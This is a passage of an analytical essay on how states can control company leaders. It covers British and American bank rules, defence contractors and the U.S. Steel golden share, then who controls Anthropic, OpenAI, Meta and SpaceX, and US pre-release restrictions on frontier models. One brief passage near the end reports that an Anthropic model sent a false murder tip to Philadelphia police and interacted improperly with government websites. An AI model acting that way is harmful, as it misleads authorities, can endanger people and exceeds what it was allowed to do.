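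The proposed controls would cover the transfer of a model to users abroad, but not access to the same model through a website or app. That exemption makes more sense for keeping technology in China than for protecting against catastrophic harm, because someone could use a dangerous model online to plan an attack. A safety regulator would have some reason to treat open release more strictly, since a lab can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it would be unlikely to exempt online services altogether.

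In these cases, officials never made a lab delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of catastrophic risk. They may have done so privately, and a government that treats AI as a strategic secret would be unlikely to announce it. The public cases show that the Chinese state can influence release decisions at private labs, but not that it has used this influence for safety. Some of the restrictions could do harm, because researchers who can't travel will find it harder to work with foreign colleagues, including on safety.

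The Chinese evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of premise 3. The Party and the state can put heavy pressure on the people who run private companies, and block some of their decisions, without owning the companies. But they don't appear to have a general right to appoint or remove those people, like the one the Organization Department has in the core state firms. Where the Party has a formal say over posts in a private company, that say usually comes from a small shareholding or a charter the shareholders approved.

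A government elsewhere couldn't easily copy this pressure, either, because it depends on officials who need no court order to stop a founder from leaving the country, and who also influence his credit, permits and choice of investors. The pressure also works best when companies can guess what officials want. Chinese labs have heard for years that Beijing wants domestic chips and faster progress in AI. If officials also wanted a lab to hold back a profitable but dangerous model, they would probably have to say so and be able to judge which models were dangerous.

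## How regulators elsewhere approve and remove private managers

Chinese officials can put heavy pressure on private managers but don't seem to have a general right to choose or dismiss them. British and American regulators have legal powers over who runs private companies in only a few industries, but they don't need to own shares to use them. A British bank needs a regulator's approval for a new chief executive, and an American regulator can order a private bank to remove one.

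### Britain's rules for senior bankers

Two regulators run Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave. The regime began with banks in March 2016, following a parliamentary inquiry into the conduct of senior bankers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the warning in the inquiry's report that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The inquiry found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

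The regime is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It covers chief executives, heads of finance and operations, and some part-time directors, such as the chairs of the board and its risk committee.

Suppose a bank wants to hire a new head of operations. The bank must first satisfy itself that she is honest, competent and financially sound, and get references from her employers over the past six years. It then applies to the regulators, attaching a statement of responsibilities that sets out what she will answer for. It must also keep a map of how all its senior managers' duties fit together. The regulators check the papers, interview about 5% of candidates, and have three months to decide. If they want to refuse her or approve her only with conditions, they must issue a warning notice and then a decision notice, and she or the bank can take the case to a tribunal.

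The regulators therefore have a veto, but the bank's board still finds and chooses the candidates. The regulators also influence how the bank divides up work, because a senior manager on the list has to be responsible for matters such as outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers. When supervisors find a problem, they increasingly ask the bank to name the manager who will fix it. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook".

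Once in the job, the manager has a "duty of responsibility". Oliveira, Walters and Zamil (2023), in *When the music stops*, a comparison of bank rules in six jurisdictions, explain how it works. She is guilty of misconduct if three things are true:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement
- she was responsible for that part of the business at the time
- she didn't take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

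The regulators have to prove all three. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016.

Under its guidance, the PRA judges what is reasonable case by case, considering the size and complexity of the bank, what the manager knew, how long she had been in the job, and whether she monitored work she had delegated. A new head of operations would be wise to review her department when she arrives and keep a record of the review.

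Alongside this duty, senior managers must follow separate conduct rules, which also require them to take reasonable steps. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 under one of these rules for not taking reasonable steps to manage the outsourcing behind the move. The case concerned careless preparation for a risky launch, which is closer to a safety failure than most of the corruption cases against Chinese oil executives. But the fine came five years after the move, too late to protect any customers.

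Under the "certification" half of the regime, the bank itself must confirm every year that more junior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Parliament's inquiry thought regulators had been approving too many people to look closely at the ones who mattered. The old rules covered about 14,800 people at banks and insurers, whereas the PRA counted about 7,850 senior posts under the new rules.

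### Refusals and sanctions

The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020. It approved 1,146, including some left over from the year before. Firms withdrew 98, and the PRA had by then never formally refused anyone.

The usual argument that a veto matters even if nobody has ever used it is that unsuitable candidates withdraw when they see that the regulator is unhappy, which spares everyone the formal notices and the risk of a tribunal case. The 98 withdrawals, about 7% of applications, are consistent with this. But some candidates must have withdrawn because they took another job or because the bank changed its plans, and the PRA's figures don't separate the reasons. So 7% is probably an upper limit on the share of applicants the regulator turned away, though it leaves out anyone the banks may have decided not to propose.

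The regime may put off good candidates too. When the regime began in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts and that some important ones were playing down their importance. Most firms later told the PRA they could still recruit the people they needed, although some had trouble hiring technology specialists from outside finance.

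Sanctions are also rare. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation, and the cases it had finished by then mostly concerned breaches of older rules. Law Gazette's *The low down*, published about four years after the regime started, counted one person sanctioned under it.

The best-known case is that of Jes Staley. As chief executive of Barclays, he tried to find out who had written a whistleblower's letter. The regulators fined him for this in 2018, but he kept his job. The FCA later banned him from senior posts in finance over a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, more than three years after he had left Barclays. British regulators can evidently end a powerful banker's career, but in this case they didn't remove him from the bank he was running.

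Banks report few of their own leaders. They must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, and in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers. McNulty's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses 'suspiciously' low* gives a similar picture for the FCA, where 96 of more than 15,000 misconduct reports in the three years to late 2024 concerned senior leaders. Their share should be small because they are a small part of the workforce, but the people who decide whether to report a boss usually work for him.

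Oliveira and colleagues found little sign that rules of this kind had led to more enforcement in either Britain or Australia, which has a similar regime. They suggest that managers may fix problems before a case becomes necessary, or that regulators may find "reasonable steps" too hard to judge, lack the staff to build a case, or fear losing in court. Any of these would result in few sanctions, so it isn't possible to tell from the number of sanctions alone whether the threat works.

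### Whether bankers behave differently

For its evaluation, the PRA asked banks and insurers whether the regime had meaningfully changed behaviour. Of the 119 firms that answered, 96% said it had changed behaviour for the better, as did 94% of the 117 senior managers.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The question was about the industry in general, so a respondent could say yes without having changed anything herself. Respondents also depended on the PRA to approve them for their next job. The PRA itself advised "a degree of caution" about a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. Several of its other findings were less favourable to the new regime. For example, banks had cut the bonuses of people responsible for nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the data didn't show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more common.

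A separate industry body, the Banking Standards Board, surveyed bank employees instead of their bosses. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This improvement is much smaller than the one leaders reported themselves, but more believable. It may have causes other than the regime, since the survey covered more employees over time and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

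Other studies also rely mainly on what bankers say. *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, published by Mondaq, reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk. For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were subject to it. Summarizing that work, Hickman (2024) writes that the regime had made senior managers take more responsibility, but that people still disagreed about enforcement and its effect on bank culture. Nearly two years earlier, in *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) had judged the regime sound in principle but short of its aims in practice.

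The Australian evidence is more detailed. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews of executives and their subordinates at 15 organisations. It found that the accountability rules made executives feel more accountable and think more carefully about risk. The subordinates' accounts are useful because they have less reason to overstate how diligent executives are. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports that the main complaint was the paperwork needed to document the reasonable steps executives took. Few reported excessive fear or trouble with recruitment, and some banks benefited more than others.

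None of these studies measured whether banks took fewer risks, for example by comparing their loan losses or capital before and after the rules. Peter Koudijs and his co-authors did measure risk, though under a very different system, in a study of American bankers before the financial crisis of 1873. Many bank managers then were large shareholders who could lose much of their wealth if the bank failed. New marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law took effect, so two bankers in similar jobs could have quite different amounts to lose depending on when they married.

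The bankers with less to lose took more risk, measured by how much their banks borrowed and how risky their loans were, according to ScienceBlog's *Should bankers be forced to put some skin in the game*. This is good evidence that personal consequences affect how managers run a bank. But those consequences were financial and automatic, while the British regime relies on a regulator to notice a mistake, prove it and decide to act, and it looks weakest at those steps.

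### Cutting the burden

Britain's government and regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly to help the financial industry grow. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government says it will let the regulators drop prior approval for some senior posts. A bank would check the candidate itself and then notify the regulator, which could still intervene later. The government would also remove the annual certification of more junior staff from the statute and let the regulators write lighter rules.

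Most of the 58 responses to the government's consultation supported the changes, but most of the named organisations that responded were financial firms and their trade bodies. A minority of respondents warned that banks might make unsuitable appointments under pressure, for instance from a parent company's headquarters. The changes need an act of Parliament, and the government promised to introduce a bill when parliamentary time allowed.

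The regulators made smaller changes themselves in April 2026. Previously, when a senior manager left unexpectedly, a stand-in could do the job for 12 weeks without approval. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the bank now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and the stand-in can carry on while the regulators consider it. In exchange, stand-ins must follow the senior managers' conduct rules. The PRA's median decision time also fell from 62 days to 28 in a year.

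One planned reform deals with a problem that the legal safeguards created. The regulators can already approve someone for a limited time or with conditions, but they seldom do, because it triggers the same formal notices as a refusal and the notices carry a stigma. A regulator that must either approve a candidate or start a legal dispute will mostly approve, or quietly encourage the bank to withdraw. The government wants to let banks apply for a conditional approval themselves, with no notice if the regulator agrees.

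The reforms would keep the duty of responsibility. If they go through, Britain will rely somewhat less on checking managers before they start and more on holding them to account afterwards, which is the part of the system regulators have used least.

### American banks: approval in trouble, removal for cause

American regulators have no general veto over bank executives. Under section 32 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which Congress added in 1989, a bank must give at least 30 days' notice before appointing a director or senior executive, but only if it is short of capital or its regulator has found it to be in "troubled condition". The regulator can block the appointment if the person's competence, experience, character or integrity suggests that appointing them would be against the interests of depositors or the public. The candidate can appeal within the agency. Regulators make most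 of these decisions in private, so outsiders can't easily count the refusals.

The trigger limits this power, because a bank that looks healthy can appoint anyone, including someone who later gets it into trouble.

The power to remove people applies at any bank. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) traces its history at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which supervises many of the country's banks. Congress first granted the power in 1933, hoping that bankers would listen to their supervisors' informal advice if the supervisors could dismiss them. In 1966 it restricted removal to cases of personal dishonesty, because senators worried that officials might dismiss bankers over differences of opinion about management.

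That protected honest bankers who were bad at their jobs. A government review in 1977 found that most bank failures in the previous five years had involved managers who were incompetent or made loans to serve themselves. Congress loosened the test in 1978 and again in 1989. To remove someone today, a regulator has to establish three things:

- **Conduct:** the person broke a law or a regulator's order, engaged in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
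- **Effect:** the bank lost money or suffered other damage, or probably would, or its depositors' interests were harmed, or the person gained from the conduct.
- **Culpability:** the person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The regulator serves the banker with a notice of the charges, and he can have a hearing before an administrative judge. The regulator then makes the final decision, which he can challenge in a federal appeals court. In urgent cases, the regulator can suspend him during the proceedings. A removal order normally bars him from the whole banking industry, and since 1989 regulators have been able to issue one up to six years after he leaves.

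Officials did not always understand their power to remove managers. After Penn Square Bank failed in 1982, an official from one of the agencies told Congress that the agency could remove only dishonest bankers, though Congress had abolished that requirement four years earlier. The agency had earlier made the bank sign an agreement to stop its unsound practices, which the chairman of the House banking committee compared to "a flogging with a wet noodle".

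The Federal Reserve then became more active, issuing about eleven removals, suspensions and bans a year from 1984 to 1988, nearly all against directors and officers. Even so, 534 insured institutions failed in 1989. Lin and Menand blame wider weaknesses in the system and limits on which banks the Federal Reserve could reach. The failures suggest that dismissing individual managers can't make up for bad rules across an industry, but they don't show that removals were useless.

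From 1989 to 1993, more than 75% of the Federal Reserve's domestic removal orders were against presidents, chief executives, chairmen and directors. But in the five years to 2019, 72% were against junior and mid-level employees whose banks had already fired them. In one typical case, the Fed banned a former bank teller who had lost her job for stealing $21,200. From 1989 to 2019, the Fed averaged 7.2 actions a year, and 91% of its orders concerned people who no longer worked at a bank.

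Only three of 190 actions were for poor oversight or reckless management, and two of those involved supervisors of the same rogue trader. The Federal Reserve removed no top executive of a major bank over the 2008 crisis. America's largest banks paid about $195 billion in fines and settlements over roughly twenty years and admitted to offences including fraud, bribery and price fixing, so good behaviour can't explain these low numbers.

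In a summary of their article, Lin and Menand (2021) put much of the blame on the legal test. It sets the same standard of culpability for everyone, but a chief executive mostly supervises and rarely breaks the rules himself. It is much harder for a regulator to show that a chief executive wilfully disregarded a danger four levels below him than to show that a teller took money. They want Congress to make failure of oversight a ground for removal in its own right. The British duty of responsibility is close to this, because a manager can breach it simply by not doing enough.

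The Federal Reserve's record covers only part of American enforcement, because two other agencies hold the same power. In 2020 one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, barred John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The agency acted more than three years after he had left the bank. Oliveira and colleagues note that the United States has more public enforcement against individual bankers than the other places they studied, although most of it concerns mid-level staff or the heads of small banks.

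Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026), in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*, think regulators have shown that they won't use such discretion well. Congress told them after the 2008 crisis to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk, and fifteen years later they still hadn't. The three propose fining executives about five years' total pay if their negligence materially raises the risk of a bank's collapse, and up to three times that for gross negligence or crime. Certain events would start the process automatically, and insurance couldn't cover the fine. This would depend less on a regulator's courage, but it would work only where everyone can recognise the triggering event, which is harder with most dangers than with a collapsing bank.

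### Defence contractors with foreign owners

A British or Italian company can own an American firm that works on secret weapons, but it may have to give up the right to run it. The rules are in the National Industrial Security Program, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency administers for the Defense Department and many other agencies. They apply when a foreign owner has the power to affect the firm's management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified contracts, even if it has never used that power.

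The strictest common remedy is a proxy agreement. The foreign owner gives its voting rights to at least three American citizens, the proxy holders, who also sit on the board. They must have no previous connection with the firm or its owner, qualify for a security clearance, and have the government's approval. They run the firm almost as if they owned it. The owner still receives the profits and can keep a say over a few fundamental matters, such as a merger, a sale of most of the assets or a bankruptcy filing.

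A milder version, the special security agreement, lets the owner keep some board seats, but government-approved outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, the British arms company, operates under one.

Under a proxy agreement, a foreign parent keeps its shares but loses its power over personnel. It may own the whole company and still be unable to dismiss the chief executive. This is strong evidence that the law can separate ownership from power over managers. The proxy holders choose the managers and the government only approves the proxy holders, so the power doesn't pass to the state.

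The government has more direct power over a contractor's own leaders, even if the firm is entirely American. The chairman of the board and the most senior manager must hold security clearances at the same level as the firm's. Officials don't have to prove misconduct to refuse a clearance, because they can grant one only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and any doubt counts against the applicant. A contractor's employee who is refused can have a hearing before an administrative judge and then go to an appeal board. Courts hardly ever reconsider the merits, following the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. If the top manager can't get a clearance, the firm has to put someone else in charge or lose its classified work.

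These arrangements are harder to judge than the banking rules because much of their record is confidential. In 2005 Congress's audit office concluded that the Defense Department couldn't be sure its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was good enough. Approving a contractor's board does little to help if the government learns of the foreign owner too late. One foreign-owned firm appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protection was in place.

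### The golden share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and President Biden had blocked this one in January. President Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government one special share. The share brings no profits, so Nippon Steel has the whole economic interest in the company.

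The government can appoint one independent director. The company also needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investment of about $11 billion by 2028, or close certain plants before agreed dates. Trump or his nominee decides whether to consent while he is in office, and the Treasury and Commerce departments decide afterwards. The agreement also requires the chief executive and most directors to be American citizens, but the government doesn't choose the chief executive.

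The share gave the government leverage within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that it would stop processing steel there but keep paying them. According to press reports, the commerce secretary told the company's chief executive that the president would use his rights to block the move, and the company reversed its decision. The government got its way without a formal refusal, much as British regulators do when a bank withdraws a candidate.

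The president needs credible evidence of a threat to national security to block a takeover, but once the golden share existed he could refuse consent for any reason, so the government didn't have to prove anything about Granite City. Keeping the Illinois plant open may help national security, but it is also popular in the state. Like the Chinese golden share at Weibo, this one gives its holder more power over decisions than over managers.

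### The powers compared

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Form of power | What the state must show | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British prior approval | Senior managers of banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Veto | Candidate isn't fit and proper | Tribunal |
| British duty of responsibility | The same people | Fine, suspension or ban | Breach by the firm, responsibility for the area, no reasonable steps | Tribunal |
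| U.S. notice before appointment | New directors and senior executives of troubled banks | Veto | Appointment would be against depositors' or the public's interest | Within the agency |
| U.S. removal order | Anyone from directors to junior staff at any insured bank | Removal and ban | Misconduct, harmful effect or gain, and culpability | Federal appeals court |
| U.S. proxy agreement | Boards of foreign-owned defence contractors | Approval of those who fill the seats | Foreign power over the firm, even if unused | Very limited |
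| U.S. key-manager clearance | Top managers of all contractors with classified work | Veto, and in effect removal | Doubt about the person's reliability | Hearing and appeal board |
| U.S. Steel golden share | One company | One board seat, and vetoes over decisions | Nothing, once the share exists | Very limited |

The power seems easier to use when the state has less to prove. The golden share changed a company's decision within weeks, while the Federal Reserve has hardly ever met the standard for removing a chief executive who merely supervised badly. But a power that requires no proof is also the easiest to misuse, because an official who could dismiss a banker over a difference of opinion could also dismiss him over politics. The senators who restricted bank removals in 1966 had the risk of misuse in mind.

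### What the companies get in return

These arrangements support premise 3 more directly than anything in China's private sector. In banking and defence, the state has power over the managers of companies it doesn't own, and the law sets out how it may use that power. U.S. Steel is the only one of these cases in which the state needed a share.

But this power is narrower than the Organization Department's, because the government doesn't pick the chief executive in any of these cases. Lin and Menand describe American bank law as leaving appointments to private shareholders while letting public officials remove people for cause. Regulators can block or remove a bad manager, but the owners choose the replacement and may well choose someone with the same priorities.

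In each case, the company also wants something from the state. A bank needs a licence, and in the United States the government insures its deposits. A contractor wants classified work, and Nippon Steel wanted permission for a takeover. A company that doesn't want these things can avoid the conditions. To gain similar power over another industry, a government would have to offer something comparable or ban companies from operating without approval.

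Unlike the Organization Department, a British or American regulator cannot promote managers. Its bans also apply only within the industry it regulates, so a banker whom the Federal Reserve has barred for life can still run a software company.

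## Who holds power over the leaders of frontier AI labs

No regulator approves the heads of American AI labs, so their boards, and whoever chooses the boards, hold most of the power over them. Premise 4 is based on the claim that lab leaders make the safety decisions. If someone else can overrule them, an outside body that could dismiss only the chief executive might have no power over the person who makes the final decision.

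### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The board has seven seats. As at other companies, it selects and oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*.

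The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder business. The class now consists of a single share with no expiry date, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

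Anthropic's trust is the body around the American labs that most resembles the Party's Organization Department, because it fills top posts at a company whose profits belong to others. But Anthropic created the trust, and the company's founders helped select the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

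Accounts differ on how much power the trust has over company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop them. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic denies in the filing that the trustees have authority over strategy or daily management. Both could be right if the trust acts through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026) based on the company's charter before the listing, notes that Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice would give the trust's directors time to object.

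In October 2026 the trust had four trustees: Neil Shah, its chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want an executive job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he had been lenient with the company.

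None of the trust's four members is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members may judge a chief executive's honesty very well but be less able to tell whether his engineers have tested a model properly.

### The founders' vote

Seven of Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes on general matters through a company called Founder LLC, which holds one share with 50.1% of those votes. The share has no economic rights, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Each of the seven also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which together amount to roughly a tenth of the company, going by Lichtenberg's figures.

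A majority of Founder LLC's seven members decides how it votes, so any four can direct the whole 50.1%, as Wise points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If no majority forms, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, so public investors could decide the result.

The founders normally decide by vote who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. Dario Amodei holds one, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, holds another. The third was still unfilled when Reuters saw a draft of the filing, according to the Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Both Amodeis are members of Founder LLC, so they help decide whether they keep their own seats.

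### A dispute over one model

Suppose tests show that a new Anthropic model could help attackers shut down a power grid. The trustees want the company to hold it back, but the chief executive wants to release it.

The trustees can't order him to wait. The board presumably could, but it's unclear whether he would have to ask it first. Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), another Reuters story, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust apparently chose both as directors.

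If the trust's four directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three and stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. If they side with him, the trustees can try to replace them, but one of the four, the "designated" director, is harder to replace. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's staff, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch.

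Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors to do this job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

In an open conflict, the trust can fill three seats without anyone's agreement, the founders can normally fill three, and the staff might decide the seventh. This probably explains Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders don't receive the special voting shares that Anthropic issues to employees, so they would have to persuade their staff. Employees who feared the model might side with the trust, while others might worry more about how a delay would affect the value of their shares.

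In October 2026 the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, short of a majority, because one of its four seats had been vacant since May. According to loops, the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would clearly have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but perhaps not in a vote on a release date.

### How the two powers could end

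The founders' power ends if Founder LLC includes fewer than three of them for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave it. A founder can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If an outside body forced out only the chief executive, the other six would still control the 50.1%.

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. Replacing the board will then take longer for anyone, including a hostile buyer. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

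How the trust itself could end is harder to establish. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. In October 2026, loops found no such failsafe in Anthropic's charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

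If that rule survived the listing, and if Anthropic counts votes under it as it does on general matters, the majority would require votes from both the founders and other shareholders. So the trust would be fairly safe from angry investors, but less safe if the founders and investors both wanted to get rid of it.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the company. Investors who hold the other 74% have most of the claim on profits but cannot appoint or remove directors.

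The attorneys general of Delaware and California could influence OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and operating in California. Each could have gone to court over a restructuring that neglected the charity's purpose, and each set conditions for not objecting. One of Delaware's conditions requires the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

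The California memorandum also covers model releases. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee disagrees, it can stop the release without dismissing anyone.

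OpenAI's own procedures are the clearest support for the first half of premise 4. They make the chief executive responsible for release decisions and name a body that can overrule him, so a supervisor who wanted to influence those decisions would know whom to approach.

The foundation's power over the commercial board is not fully independent, because many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards and would have to dismiss themselves to remove the commercial one. Party committees in Chinese state firms have a similar problem. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, thinks the agreement protects the charity better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors who sit on both boards will find the potential profits hard to ignore.

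Two people partly address this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Both could hear what the company's directors were planning without sharing responsibility for its profits.

A right to dismiss the chief executive may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within a week.

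### Founders who control their companies

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the shareholders' vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to Ya Libnan, SpaceX's recent stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands.

Google DeepMind, a division of Google, builds the company's AI models. The division's head reports to the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, who could replace him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of its shareholder votes but no longer manage the company.

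| Lab | Who could dismiss the chief executive | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, with four of seven directors chosen by the trust | Management, or probably the board; the final say is unclear |
| OpenAI | The commercial board, which the foundation can replace | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee |
| Google | Alphabet's board, which its founders can replace | Alphabet's management or board |
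| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg, or the board at some risk to its members |
| SpaceX | The board, but Musk has the most power over who sits on it | Musk, or the board at some risk to its members |

Removing the chief executive of Meta or SpaceX wouldn't be enough to end his control of the company. If a regulator removed Zuckerberg, he would keep his shares and could use them to elect directors who would hire someone he trusted. American banking law addresses this problem by barring a banker under a removal order from voting for a bank's directors, however many shares he owns. A similar power over AI labs would need a similar rule, which would restrict the rights of ownership as well as the choice of managers.

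Outsiders can still make such a company pay for its decisions. Shareholder activists spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but Meta resisted them and they couldn't outvote Zuckerberg. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve its legal problems over the issue, Ya Libnan reports.

### What the federal government asks for

According to Reuters, the six signatories of the voluntary White House Accord have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the companies may end up regulating one another as well as themselves, outside formal government monitoring.

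An internal safety team could improve decisions if the chief executive listens to it. But he or his deputies would normally hire its members, set their budget and decide whether to follow their advice. The standards may change this, for instance by letting the team report directly to the board. Even then, the government would influence how a lab organises its work without gaining a say over who leads it.

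The administration treats some safety duties as mandatory. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that reporting security incidents and remedying any harm was "not optional" for AI companies. VandeHei and Allen point out that the president had endorsed voluntary oversight only weeks earlier.

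### Testing and "licensing" before release

Washington has influenced releases more directly. The sequence began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a think tank critical of the administration, sets out what followed:

- **2 June:** President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for frontier models. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing.
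- **12 June:** The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them.
- **26 June:** OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the government had asked for this and called it "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch.
- **8 July:** Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.
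- **Early August:** The administration reportedly finished the framework but didn't publish it.

The think tank argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. It accepts that no single step does, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

"Licensing" describes OpenAI's behaviour quite well. The company showed the government its model before launch, limited the release on request, and widened it after officials agreed. Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI wouldn't have chosen the delay. The company had also just seen the government take a rival's models off the market. The word is a slight exaggeration if it means that releasing a model without permission is an offence, since nobody has identified a published rule to that effect.

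The American restrictions are better evidence of a government influencing a safety decision than any public case from China's private labs. American officials restricted models at least partly because of what people might do with them, without owning shares in either company. There is less evidence on whether the restrictions made anyone safer. OpenAI's limited launch lasted about twelve days, and outsiders can't tell what officials learned from it or whether OpenAI changed the model.

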